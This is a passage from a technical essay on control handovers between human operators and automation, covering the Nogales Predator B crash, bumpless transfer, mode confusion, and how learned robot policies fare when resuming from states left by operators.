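| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the wind) | Narrows the iris |

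The camera lever was usually in the middle position, which would stop the engine if the second console took over flying. The checklist therefore required the pilot to match the levers before switching.

SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, an entry on an aviation safety website, reproduces parts of the NTSB's factual report on an incident in which a pilot switched consoles while controlling an unmanned aircraft. The pilot began his second spell of the night at 3 a.m. Soon afterwards, a screen on the first console went blank, then came back with the aircraft's data frozen. The pilot told the agent that he needed the other console, and the agent left the ground station. The pilot checked the ignition and the stability system on the second console, but he did not use the checklist or match the levers on the two consoles. He later said he had been in a "hurry". When he switched consoles,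 the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display did not normally show engine data, because a camera operator has no use for them. Another screen showed them, but among several other highlighted warnings in no order of priority. An alarm sounded, but its tone was the same for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped. The second console was working, but the pilot found it hard to tell whether it had frozen too. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly.

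Instead, the pilot handed control to the aircraft's software by shutting down the ground data terminal, which carried the radio link. He expected the aircraft to start its pre-programmed lost-link route, climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a set course until contact returned. The software started the route, but without an engine the aircraft could only descend, and the software could not reopen the fuel valve.

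The aircraft had an automatic ignition system, but it needed a satellite signal, and the aircraft had switched off its satellite equipment to save the battery, according to Carrigan, Long and colleagues in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*. The aircraft had also switched off its transponder, so air traffic controllers could no longer track it. The aircraft sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna, which ended any chance of restoring the radio link, and crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

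Two handovers failed within minutes. The switch between consoles stopped the engine, and the handover to the autonomy disconnected the pilot, who could still have restarted the engine.

The NTSB gave the probable causes as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor, who should have been in the ground station. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B. When the instructor arrived, he saw that the controls were in the wrong positions. Carrigan and colleagues put more weight on the design of the lever and the backup systems, and on the lack of a simulator for practising emergencies.

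The consoles had locked up nine times in the three months before the crash, including twice on the day of the crash, and staff had come to treat this as routine and restart the equipment. Before the flight, technicians had swapped the main processor boards between the two consoles. The NTSB noted that this may have moved the fault to the backup.

### An earlier warning and a proposed interlock

The same thing had happened in July 2004 to an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, while the US Coast Guard was operating it. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes the incident, citing a personal communication. One console malfunctioned, and the crew took so long to move to the other that the aircraft began its lost-link procedure. When the second console came online, the engine stopped, apparently because a fuel switch on that console was in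 the wrong position. The pilot used a checklist to restart the engine in time to save the aircraft, then climbed back to the original altitude.

Williams published his report in April 2006, the month of the Nogales crash. He had already suggested a remedy, a "yoked" interface between control stations. Before control passed, a protocol would make sure that every setting on the receiving station matched the sending station's.

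A less ambitious proposal after the crash would have added an interlock, a safeguard that blocks control from passing between the consoles until their levers were in matching positions. In October 2007, the NTSB could not say whether this worked, because Customs and Border Protection and General Atomics had not released the design details.

Even a perfect transfer interlock, which compares two consoles, would not stop a pilot from moving the wrong lever in flight. In April 2012, an MQ-9A Reaper, a military version of the Predator B, crashed into the sea minutes after taking off from the Seychelles. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the operator had moved the condition lever to a position that shut off the fuel.

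### Mismatched and leftover commands

The same kind of mismatch between the old controller and the new one can affect any setting. Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2021), in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, asked 23 participants about hazards they had met while operating remotely piloted aircraft and collected 90 incidents. In one, a crew was testing a handover on the ground. The first station had the engine at idle and the parking brake on, but the receiving station had the power at 80% and the brake off. When control switched, the engine revved up and the aircraft jumped its chocks. In flight, 80% power could have been harmless and idle dangerous, so no single default setting is safe for every transfer.

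A command that is still pending when control changes can also take effect on the wrong aircraft. Williams describes a US Army crew that lost two Shadow aircraft in one mission. The first was damaged on landing, and the crew sent a command to stop its engine, but its broken antenna could not receive it. The command stayed pending in the ground station. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow on its approach, it received the command, stopped its engine and crashed. If each command had carried the identity of its intended aircraft, the second Shadow could have rejected it. Giving commands an expiry time would also help when a broken link is restored, because inputs the pilot made during the interruption could otherwise take effect all at once.

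A careful handover can also reveal an error, because it gives someone a reason to check settings that the previous crew had stopped looking at. Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, quotes a pilot whose crew had not updated the lost-link route during a flight. If the link had failed at one point in the flight, the aircraft would have tried to fly through terrain to its next waypoint. The crew discovered this while handing over to the next operators.

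### Bumpless transfer

Mismatches also occur inside software, where no lever shows them. Engineers in factories often switch a valve or motor between manual and automatic control, and they call a switch that causes no jump "bumpless transfer". To see where a jump can come from, consider a common type of controller, which calculates its command *u* as

*u* = *K*p · *e* + *I*

Here *e* is the error, the difference between the target and the measured value, and *K*p sets how strongly the controller reacts to it. The integral, *I*, is a running total of past errors, multiplied by a constant. It lets the controller correct a small error that would otherwise persist, such as the sag of an arm under a load. But it also makes the command depend on past errors, which may no longer be relevant after a period of human control.

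Suppose an operator is moving one joint of a robot arm, and the last command is a torque of 0.6 newton metres. The operator then hands back to a controller with *K*p = 2. The error is 0.1, and *I* still has a value of 1.0 from before the operator took over. The new command is

2 × 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.2

so the torque doubles in an instant, although neither the arm nor the target has moved. To prevent this, the software can set *I* at the moment of transfer to the operator's last command minus the reaction to the current error:

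*I* = 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4

The controller then starts at 2 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6, exactly where the operator stopped, and changes the torque gradually from there.

The jump can be much bigger if the controller keeps adding up errors while the operator is in control. If *I* grows each second by half the error, an error of 0.1 that lasts a minute adds 3.0 to *I*. The command after the handback would then be 4.2, seven times the operator's last command.

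The software can update *I* continuously instead of resetting it at the last moment. The online tutorial *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* does this with a tracking input, which adjusts the controller so that its output equals the command in force. The controller is then ready even if the handback comes without warning, for example because the operator's link has failed.

*Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control (2019)* describes a different approach, in which the controllers calculate only changes to the command and a shared component adds them up. A new controller has no total of its own, so it has to start from the old command. In a test, the output stayed smooth when control passed between two automatic methods, both in a steady state and while the system was still settling.

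Designers can also blend the two commands. *An Adaptive Framework for Reliable Trajectory Following in Changing-Contact Robot Manipulation Tasks (2021)* does this for a robot arm that changes its stiffness before touching a surface. During the transition, the old controller's share of the command falls steadily from 100% to zero while the new controller's share rises. In the joint example, a two-second blend would reach 0.9 after one second and 1.2 at the end. Blending makes the change gradual, but the stale integral still affects the result.

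Blending commands is also riskier between a human and a robot than between two controllers with the same goal. If the operator is steering left around a van and the software plans to pass it on the right, the average of the two commands steers the robot toward the van.

### What a smooth transfer leaves unsolved

A command that starts smoothly can still take the robot to the wrong place. Suppose an operator moves an arm 30 centimetres away from a jammed part and then hands back control. If the controller's target is still next to the jam, the arm will move gently back to it. In a post on ISA Interchange, a blog for automation engineers, Brian Hrankowsky writes that nearly everyone in his plants uses the term "bumpless transfer" in a stricter sense that rules this out. On a return to automatic control, the target first changes to the current measured value, and the controller does nothing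 until either value changes. The arm would then stay where the operator left it until the software chose a new target, though the software may not be able to choose a good one from an unfamiliar position.

Continuity is also the wrong aim when the last command was dangerous. Hobbs describes how an aircraft that loses its link at first keeps following the pilot's last command, because starting the lost-link procedure after every brief interruption would be disruptive. If the pilot had just begun a short turn towards rising ground, they may be unable to command the aircraft to turn back. The same problem arises when a remote driver loses the link with the accelerator pressed. The onboard system should then brake, even though braking is a sharp change from the last command.

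A faster switch does not solve the problem either, because a wrong command would just take effect sooner. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction (2026)* presents software that changes a robot's control method in under 0.1 milliseconds. That speed is useful when a robot has to react while touching a person, but it hardly matters for a remote operator. The latency of Waymo's overseas staff is 250 milliseconds, at least 2,500 times as long as the switch.

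### When the hand controller and the arm are in different poses

Many remote operators move a robot arm with a hand-held device whose movements the arm copies. While the software is in control, the arm moves without the device, or the operator puts the device down somewhere else, so their positions no longer match. If the device's position becomes the arm's target when the operator reconnects, the arm will lunge to that position. A mismatch of 15 centimetres is enough for the arm to hit a person standing next to it or break the part in its gripper.

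One remedy is clutching, which works like lifting a computer mouse and putting it down elsewhere without moving the cursor. The arm copies only the movement that the hand makes after the operator connects:

arm target = arm position at connection + (hand position now − hand position at connection)

If the arm is at 40 centimetres and the hand at 25, the arm's target on connection is 40, so the arm stays still. When the hand moves to 27, the arm moves to 42. *Elly (2022)*, a system for robot arms that drive screws, uses a related correction that accounts for how far the hand device moved while the operator was disconnected.

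Clutching works less well for rotation. If the operator's hand is 15 centimetres out of place, moving it left still moves the robot's arm left. But if the hand points forwards while the gripper points down, a twist of the wrist may turn the gripper in a direction the operator did not expect. The operator's hand may also be near the limit of its reach when control begins, so the operator has to disconnect and reposition it.

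A second remedy is to require the operator to match the device to the arm's pose before taking control. The software shows the arm's pose and connects the device only when the two poses match within a small tolerance. The operator has to look closely at the arm before moving it, which may also help with orientation. But this takes time, and the arm has to hold still in the meantime.

The third is a motorised device that follows the arm while the software is in control. It is the physical counterpart of the tracking input, and Williams's yoked control stations use the same idea. Because the device already matches the arm's pose, the operator can take over at once. An operator with a hand on it can also feel what the arm is doing. However, the software has to distinguish a deliberate push from the resistance of a hand that is just in the way, or it may start an unintended takeover.

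| Remedy | Wait before the operator can act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clutching | None | Hand and arm stay out of line, which is most confusing in rotation |
| Alignment before engagement | As long as the matching takes | Unsuitable if the arm cannot hold still |
| Motorised device | None, if the motors have kept up | Cost, and accidental takeovers |

Designers can combine these remedies, for example by clutching position and aligning only rotation. Alignment suits a planned takeover of an arm that has stopped, while a forced takeover needs a remedy that works immediately. This ranking is based on how the remedies work, not on accident data. The demonstration of *Elly* shows that an arm can follow the hand again after a period of autonomy, but it does not compare the correction with alignment or motorised devices.

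A remote driver can have the same problem with a steering wheel. If the car's front wheels are turned fully left and the operator's steering wheel is straight, the front wheels will swing back to straight when the operator connects. This does little harm when the car is stopped, but at speed the car would swerve suddenly.

### Mode confusion

An operator can misunderstand what the controls do even when they match the robot's state. Carrigan and colleagues attribute the Nogales crash partly to mode confusion, which occurs when someone overlooks a system's state and the system then behaves unexpectedly. The pilot moved to a console whose lever had been setting the camera's iris, and did not realise that the lever would now control the fuel.

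The crash of a US Army Hunter, which Williams describes, had the same cause, though no levers were mismatched. A maintenance worker had switched off the autopilot and forgotten to switch it back on. The take-off pilot stood outside and flew the aircraft by eye with a hand-held control box, so he did not need the autopilot and had no reason to notice it was off. He then handed over to a pilot indoors, who controlled the aircraft mainly by setting its heading, speed and altitude on dials for the autopilot to follow. The indoor pilot did not expect the autopilot to be off, failed to notice that the aircraft was descending, and could not save it.

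Remote operators of robotaxis could make similar mistakes because one person may use several control modes within a minute. For example, an operator might suggest a path through a narrow gap, which the car checks for obstacles before moving. If the suggestion fails, the operator might switch to direct driving and steer through the gap. If the car no longer checks for obstacles in that mode, an operator who still relies on the check will accept too tight a gap. Conversely, an operator who wrongly believes the software has given up control may be surprised when it brakes, and press the accelerator harder.

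In most of the transfer accidents that Williams reviewed, the crew taking over did not know how the system was set. Sometimes they had not followed a checklist properly, and sometimes the display did not show the settings well enough. A display could help by showing, before the transfer, which functions will pass to the new controller and which safeguards will stop working. For example, a message that the car will no longer brake for obstacles is much more informative than a small label that reads "manual".

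### Who has authority

Hobbs distinguishes three ways in which control can pass from one station to another.

| Style | During the transfer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seamless | Control switches instantly | Any mismatch takes effect at once |
| Make before break | Both stations can send commands | Two pilots send conflicting commands |
| Break before make | Neither station can send commands | Nobody can respond for several seconds or longer |

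The US Federal Aviation Administration said in 2013 that it would not accept transfers with a gap for future operations in civil airspace. In the Altair incident of 2004, for example, such a gap was long enough to trigger the lost-link procedure. But an overlap needs strict coordination, because each pilot may assume that the other is flying.

People can take control by accident. A pilot told NASA researchers about wanting only to receive pictures from an aircraft that another station was flying. The transmitters in the pilot's own station were still on, so pointing the antenna at the aircraft automatically gave the pilot control, though nobody had offered it.

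A handshake would prevent accidental takeovers. The current controller offers control, the new one accepts, and the robot confirms the change to both. Until that confirmation, the robot follows only the current controller. A controller that has failed, such as a frozen console, cannot offer control, so an operator needs a way to take it without an offer. Any such override makes accidental takeovers possible again, but requiring two separate actions that are never part of normal work would keep that risk small.

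Authority can also be unclear among the people in the room. One pilot told Hobbs and colleagues that several people feel responsible for an uncrewed aircraft, so many of them run to the ground station when something needs attention. At Nogales, by contrast, the procedure called for a technician to act as co-pilot during the switch, but the technician did not, and the pilot did not ask. The checklist also required someone in each seat so that the crew could reverse the transfer if it went wrong, but the agent had left and nobody was at the first console.

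### Controls that respond differently than before

Even when the settings match and everyone knows who is in charge, the operator may be used to a robot that responds differently. People who practise a movement learn how strongly and how quickly a device responds, and they adjust their movements without thinking, a process called motor adaptation. If the response changes while the operator is not in control, the learned movements are too large, too small or badly timed when the operator takes over again.

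In a 2016 experiment by Holly Russell and colleagues at Stanford University, people steered a real test car through a lane change and then let it drive itself back to the start. After several rounds, the researchers changed how far the front wheels turned for a given movement of the steering wheel. They told the drivers about the change, but the drivers still steered differently at first and needed several attempts to adjust. When the researchers restored the original steering, the drivers had to adjust again.

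The drivers in this experiment sat in the car and could feel it move. Remote drivers lack that feedback, so they may need longer to adapt, although the experiment did not test this. They may also have more to adapt to, because an operator in a pool could switch from a small car to a van between requests, and the same movement of the steering wheel would produce a different turn.

Latency can also change, because a handover may include a switch between a satellite link and a nearby ground antenna. According to Hobbs, the delay between a pilot's command and the visible response can reach one second or more over a satellite, but the ground antenna takes only around 0.1 seconds in each direction. A pilot who has learned to wait a second for each response will be too slow after a switch to the ground antenna, and a pilot used to quick responses is likely to overcorrect after a switch to the satellite.

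Designers can reduce the need to adapt by making different vehicles respond alike. For instance, software can scale the steering so that a quarter turn of the operator's wheel always produces the same curve. It cannot make a slow link faster, however. It could add a delay to the fast link to match, but this would make driving harder throughout to ease a few transfers. A few gentle movements at low speed are probably a better way to get used to a new delay.

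### Interlocks and transfer checklists

Following the Nogales checklist would have prevented the crash, but the checklist failed in the kind of emergency it was written for. A frozen screen puts a pilot under time pressure, and skipping the checks is the quickest way to save time. Carrigan and colleagues therefore propose that the system warn the pilot and block a transfer while the controls do not match. They write that more training would also help, but that designers should expect operators to make mistakes.

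An interlock needs reliable data to compare. At Nogales the first console had locked up, so its data might have been out of date. It would be safer to compare the second console's levers with the fuel valve's actual position, as reported by the aircraft. If this report is missing, the interlock has to either allow a transfer it cannot check or block it. Blocking the transfer makes a stopped robotaxi wait longer, but it leaves an aircraft with nobody flying it if its only other console has frozen.

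Software could avoid this choice by ignoring a lever after a transfer until the pilot has moved it to the setting currently in effect. At Nogales, the fuel valve would have stayed open while the lever was in the middle, and the lever would have started to work once the pilot had pushed it forward. Until then, a pilot who wanted to stop the engine might have seen the lever in the middle and believed the engine had stopped, so the display would have to show that the lever was inactive.

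The accidents suggest a short list of checks for any transfer:

- The new controller's settings match the robot's actual state.
- No old commands are waiting to take effect.
- The new operator can see the information needed for the new role, such as engine data.
- The robot, the old controller and the new controller all agree on who is in control.
- The old controller stays available until the new one has been shown to work.

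Software can run most of these checks in a fraction of a second, so operators are not tempted to skip them. For the last one, the operator must make a small, harmless input and see the robot respond. That test would have helped at Nogales, where the pilot did not know whether his second console was working and cut the link to an aircraft he could still have saved.

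## Why a robot may resume in a state it was never tested in

Even when control returns to the software without a jolt, the software has to continue from wherever the operator left the robot. Developers usually test autonomy from a limited set of prepared starting positions, and every later situation in those tests results from the software's own actions. An operator takes over where the autonomy failed, does something it would not have done, and hands back control somewhere else. The robot may then resume in a situation that no test covered.

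Suppose a robot arm loads mugs into a rack and always grips them by the handle. One mug rolls behind a box, and the arm gets stuck. The operator uses the arm to push the box aside and pick up the mug by its rim, then hands back control. The arm now has an unusual grip on the mug, next to a box that has moved. If the software has only placed mugs held by the handle, it may knock the handle against the rack.

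Tesla's crash on a grassy slope in Houston suggests a similar case for a vehicle. If an operator released the controls in such a place, the software would have to start on grass, at an angle to the road and without lane markings. The car might roll when the brakes came off, and its tilted sensors might register rising ground as an obstacle. Thousands of successful starts from a kerb would be weak evidence that it could start safely there. Aircraft software faced the same problem near Nogales, when it started a route that required a climb, although the engine had already stopped.

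### The condition for a sound handback

A handback is sound if the operator leaves the robot in a validated state, meaning one from which tests have shown that the autonomy succeeds. A state includes the robot's position, speed and grip, as well as the objects and people around it. The autonomy may also succeed from many untested states, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

Roboticists have long dealt with the same condition when one automatic controller follows another. In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999) built a robot that had to bat a thrown ball past an obstacle with a flat paddle and bring it to rest at a chosen point. No single controller could handle every position and speed of the ball. Each could steer the ball towards its own goal only from a limited range of positions and speeds, called its domain of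 attraction. They compared a controller to a funnel, which guides whatever enters its wide top towards its narrow bottom.

To cover a larger area, they arranged the funnels so that each one emptied into the next. They started with the controller that brings the ball to rest and worked backwards, adding controllers whose goals lay inside the domain of one they already had. The robot could then bring the ball to its final goal from any point in any of the domains, even if a hard knock had sent it there. There was no guarantee if the ball was outside all of them.

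In a handback, the operator takes the place of the controller that would otherwise have run before the software resumes, but nobody has designed the state in which the operator leaves the robot. For example, a remote operator whose car is behind a broken-down van may sensibly aim to get past it, but the software may be unable to start from the position in which the car ends up.

Burridge and colleagues could estimate each domain cautiously because they had a physical model of the ball and paddle. Developers rarely have such a model for a skill a robot has learned from examples. They use a related idea, the initiation set, which contains the starting states from which the skill succeeds. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of how robots and other systems learn skills in layers, equates the initiation set with the broad part of the funnel and the skill's subgoal with the narrow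 part. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) warns that a sequence of skills is likely to fail when one skill ends outside the next skill's initiation set. Even if designers match each skill's end states to the next initiation set, the end states can gradually drift away from it over a long sequence.

Developers can meet the condition by enlarging the initiation set or by bringing the robot back into it. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) takes the second approach for furniture assembly. Its method rewards each skill for ending close to states from which the next skill can start. Otherwise, the initiation sets would have to grow without limit. In the van example, the operator would do the equivalent by straightening the car in its own lane before releasing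 the controls.

*Body and Soul* (2026) specifies what a robot needs before a handback. In that system, a vision-language model, software that interprets images and text, takes over from the robot's learned skills. Before returning control, the model moves the base and hand until the target is visible and within reach, keeps hold of any object, and repeats the instruction for the current step. It then checks whether the robot is making progress. A human operator could follow the same steps. In *Res-HIL* (2026), by contrast, a human operator has to judge when the system is back in a recoverable state, and then releases control.

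Safety alone does not meet the condition. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot in a safe state may still be unable to finish its task. A car parked in front of a closed road is safe, but it will need help again as soon as it tries to continue.

### Unfamiliar surroundings and outdated memory

A handback can also fail when the robot's physical state is ordinary but the software's record of it is out of date. For example, a car in the middle of its lane will steer badly if its position estimate is half a metre off.

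| Stored information | What may change under human control | Possible result after the handback |
|---|---|---|
| Position estimate | The wheels slip on gravel | The car steers towards the edge of its lane |
| Map | The operator finds that a road is closed | The car plans a route back through the closure |
| Object tracks | A cyclist disappears behind a van | The car pulls out in front of the cyclist |
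| Task step | The operator inserts the part by hand | The arm reaches for a part that is no longer there |
| Queued actions | The operator moves the arm or the object | The arm carries out movements planned for the old scene |

This information does not have to go out of date. A car's sensors can keep running while an operator drives, so its position estimate may be as accurate after the manoeuvre as before. The danger is greater if part of the software is designed to pause during teleoperation, or if the sensors cannot detect a change. For example, a cyclist who is out of sight for 6 seconds may reappear 30 metres further on or may have stopped.

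*Physical AI* distinguishes restarting the software from recovering the robot's physical state. A restart can clear an old plan, but it cannot move a car off a slope. It can also erase useful information, such as the record of a cyclist who is temporarily out of sight.

The paddle robot of Burridge and colleagues stored no plan, so it largely avoided the problem of outdated plans. It chose a controller based on the ball's current state, so after a knock it started again from the new state. Many robots cannot work this way. An arm that assembles a gearbox may need to remember which parts are already inside, because its cameras can no longer see them.

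Queued actions are the easiest problem to fix. Many learned policies, which turn camera images and joint positions into motor commands, predict a series of actions at once. In Tang and Zhi's *AutoIntervene* (2026), each series contains 100 actions and the robot carries out 30 per second, so a full series would last more than 3 seconds. If an arm resumed an old series after the operator handed back control, it could move for seconds based on a scene that had since changed.

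Several recent systems discard old predictions when control changes. The software in *HELP* (2026) deletes them as soon as a takeover signal arrives. *NestDex* (2026), a system for robot hands, clears its accumulated predictions when the operator reverses a movement, so the abandoned attempt cannot influence the next one. In *I3L* (2026), after the operator lets go, a real robot arm holds still until the policy has made a new prediction from the corrected position.

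An outdated record of the task stage is harder to correct, because the operator may have finished part of the task or undone it. Tang and Zhi's software therefore compares the scene with every stage of its stored examples before it resumes, instead of continuing from the stage where the operator stepped in. But if two stages look alike, for example because a lid hides whether a part is inside, the operator may have to tell the software which stage comes next.

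### How small errors carry a learned policy off course

Learned policies are especially sensitive to unfamiliar states. The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to copy recorded human demonstrations. People who demonstrate a task mostly do it well, so the recordings contain few mistakes and few examples of recovering from them. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 3.68% of the recordings in a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, contained a recovery.

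A small error takes the robot to a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next error is likely to be larger. To see how quickly this can add up, suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step while it is in familiar states, and gets every later step wrong once it has made one. Over *T* steps, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly

*ε* · *T*² / 2

as long as *ε* · *T* is small. If *ε* is 0.1%, that is about 5 wrong steps in a run of 100 and nearly 20 in a run of 200. A policy that recovered from each mistake at once would average only 0.1 and 0.2.

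Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The policy runs by itself, an expert provides the correct action for each state it reaches, and the policy trains again on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the training data include the policy's own mistakes. In theory, the worst-case loss from errors then grows in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, instead of *T*², provided that an expert could recover from a single mistake with limited further loss. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derived guarantees for a version of DAgger that measures error with a logarithmic loss.

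DAgger's guarantee covers the states that the policy tends to reach by itself. The state at handback also depends on what the operator did, so the guarantee does not extend to it. If the operator leaves the robot in an unfamiliar state, the policy in the simple model above errs from the first step and gets all 100 steps wrong instead of about 5. Real policies rarely do this badly, and many can correct a small displacement, but experiments are needed to find out how large a displacement they can correct.

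### Experiments with human interventions

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used operators' interventions to train policies. Hu and colleagues gave their operators two rules. After taking over, the operator moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current step, so that the policy learns both how to retreat and how to succeed. The run ends once the step is complete. A heat map on the operator's screen helps them find familiar positions by showing where the grippers spent their time in earlier demonstrations.

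With 5 hours of training data, the resulting policy hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials on a real two-armed robot. An earlier system by another group reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The policy therefore took far less human effort to train, with a negligible difference in success rate.

In *MoE-DAgger*, Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push a cube on a lower and an upper shelf. The software requested help when its own signals did not fit the expected order of the task's stages. Once the researchers accepted a takeover, the human finished the run. The retrained policies succeeded in 84% of runs on the lower shelf and 78% on the upper one, with 50 runs on each.

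Tang and Zhi let the policy resume during data collection. Their software decided when the operator should take over and when to hand back control. After two rounds of training, average success on seven two-armed tasks, such as folding towels and packing boxes, rose from 30.9% to 80.0%. When operators made these decisions themselves, the average reached 68.6%. Tang and Zhi suggest that operators often kept control for too long, so some of the new training data covered situations that the policy could already handle.

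*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates doing a task from repairing the scene. When a ring gets stuck on its peg, for example, a recovery skill pushes it down. A vision-language model then compares the scene with pictures from the start to check that the robot can try again, and the arm returns to its home position and begins a new attempt. On four real tasks, training with interventions raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. That last gain is 8 more successes in 80 trials, which could be chance.

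| Study | Test runs without a human | Success after training | What followed a human intervention during data collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 60 (shirt hanging) | 78.3% | The run ended |
| Heo and colleagues | 50 on each of 2 tasks | 84% and 78% | The human had finished the run |
| Tang and Zhi | 25 on each of 7 tasks | 80.0% on average | The policy could resume |
| Liu, Cheng and colleagues | 20 on each of 4 tasks | 87.5% on average, with recovery skills | The next run was a new attempt |

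The researchers tested the finished policies from ordinary starting positions, with no human in control at any point, so none of these percentages is a success rate for handbacks. Better policies should need fewer takeovers and may also resume better after one, but the tests did not measure either.

Hu and colleagues ended each run because, if the policy had continued, it would have met states produced by a mixture of its own actions and the operator's. These can differ considerably from the states it reaches alone, so training on them might not have improved its independent performance. In a simulated assembly task, ending the runs produced better policies for the same amount of data. But a robot that works with an operator on standby has to continue from these mixed states.

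Among these experiments, a separate test by Tang and Zhi comes closest to measuring a handback. They moved a box by 5 centimetres so that the robot's grasp failed, and the operator put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. In 10 runs, the software took back control every time the operator had done this, and never too early. When the researchers removed the software's check on the policy's proposed movements, only 56% of its handbacks came at a valid moment.

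The test scored the timing of each handback, not whether the robot then opened the box. It also didn't put the robot in a very unfamiliar state, because the operator had returned the box to its place. Even if the policy had then succeeded in all 10 runs, the true failure rate could have been as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

*SAPS* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which 14 people could take over from a policy. The success rate was 8.3% when the policy worked alone, 44.0% when people controlled the robot throughout, and 65.5% when they took over as needed. In the last condition, people were in control about a third of the time. This suggests that a policy and an operator can do better together than either can alone. But the 65.5% combines runs in which the policy finished the task with any in which the human did, so it does not show how often a handback succeeded. Moletta, Welle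 and colleagues (2025) also returned control to a policy after corrections, in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*. Their main result is that the corrections improved later performance on three tasks more than the same number of ordinary demonstrations did.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* provides a much larger set of tests for policies that start in a bad state. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several policies in a simulator, recorded where they failed and built 2,178 test cases from those states. The policy GR00T N1.5 completed 86.5% of the tasks from their normal starting positions, but only 17.8% from the failure states. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to between 16% and 33%, depending on the group of tasks.

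Success depended heavily on the kind of damage. In one group of tasks, the policy π0 succeeded in 56% of cases where it only had to repeat a failed action, but in 8% of those where it first had to clear up a disturbance elsewhere in the scene. All six policies did worse when they committed to longer series of actions before observing the scene again. Extra training with human recoveries raised GR00T's success rate when starting from failure states to only 21.2%. Giving OpenVLA-OFT a picture of the original scene raised its success rate on one group of tasks from 19.3% to 24.7%. So software that deletes its queued actions at a handback may still benefit from keeping a record of how the task began.

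These figures are probably too pessimistic for handbacks. The states came from policies rather than operators, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues selected them because something had gone wrong. An operator would normally pick up a fallen bowl before handing back control. Still, the results show that a success rate near 100% from prepared starting positions can be a poor guide to performance from other states.

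### What untested states do to the overall risk

A few handbacks outside the validated states can account for most of the failures. If a share *q* of handbacks falls outside, the overall failure rate is

*q* × (failure rate outside) + (1 − *q*) × (failure rate inside)

Suppose that 5% of handbacks fall outside the validated states, and that the autonomy fails after 20% of these but after only 0.1% of the others. These are made-up figures. The overall failure rate is then

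0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%

or about 11 times the rate that the tests suggest. In 10,000 handbacks, there would be about 110 failures, 100 of them after the 500 handbacks outside the validated states.

| Share outside | Failure rate outside | Overall failure rate | Compared with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.3% | 3 times |
| 5% | 2% | 0.2% | 2 times |
| 5% | 20% | 1.1% | 11 times |
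| 5% | 80% | 4.1% | 41 times |
| 20% | 20% | 4.1% | 41 times |

The 80% in the fourth row is close to the failure rates in *LIBERO-RECOVER*. In the original example, making the autonomy ten times as reliable inside its validated states would reduce the overall failure rate only from 1.10% to 1.01%. Halving the share of handbacks outside those states would reduce it to 0.6%. A developer with these figures should therefore work on where operators leave the robot, or on what the software can do from there, before improving its performance inside the validated states.

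A failure in this calculation may cause only a delay, as when the robot stops and asks for help again, or it may cause a collision. A developer should therefore count harmless stops separately from collisions.

### Why 3,000 clean tests may not be enough

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests without a single failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is

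(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for starting states drawn in the same way as those in the tests. If all 3,000 tests began in states that the autonomy had reached by itself, the result would be equally clean whether the failure rate after unusual handbacks was 2% or 80%.

The developer could instead draw the starting states at random from real handbacks. With the figures from the worked example, about 150 of the 3,000 tests would then begin outside the validated states, and about 30 of those would fail. The developer would see a failure after about 91 tests on average.

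The number of different starting states matters as well as the number of tests. A developer could also reach 3,000 tests by running 100 from each of 30 states. The repetitions would help to uncover rare failures from each state. But even if the software handled all 30 states perfectly, it might still fail in nearly 10% of all states, at the same level of confidence.

### Testing from recorded handbacks

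The most direct remedy is to record the state at each handback and start tests from it. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) does something similar when one learned skill follows another. It runs the first skill many times in a simulator, stores the complete state at the end of each successful run, and trains the next skill from randomly chosen stored states. A developer could collect states from operators' handbacks in the same way and keep some for testing only. Any failure in those tests would show a state the software cannot yet handle before it causes a failure on a road.

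Replay works best in a simulator, which can store and restore everything. A real robot's log contains only what its sensors detected. It may show a mug in the gripper but not how firmly the gripper holds it, and it cannot show a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Other road users should also react to what the car does during the replay, but the log contains only how they reacted the first time.

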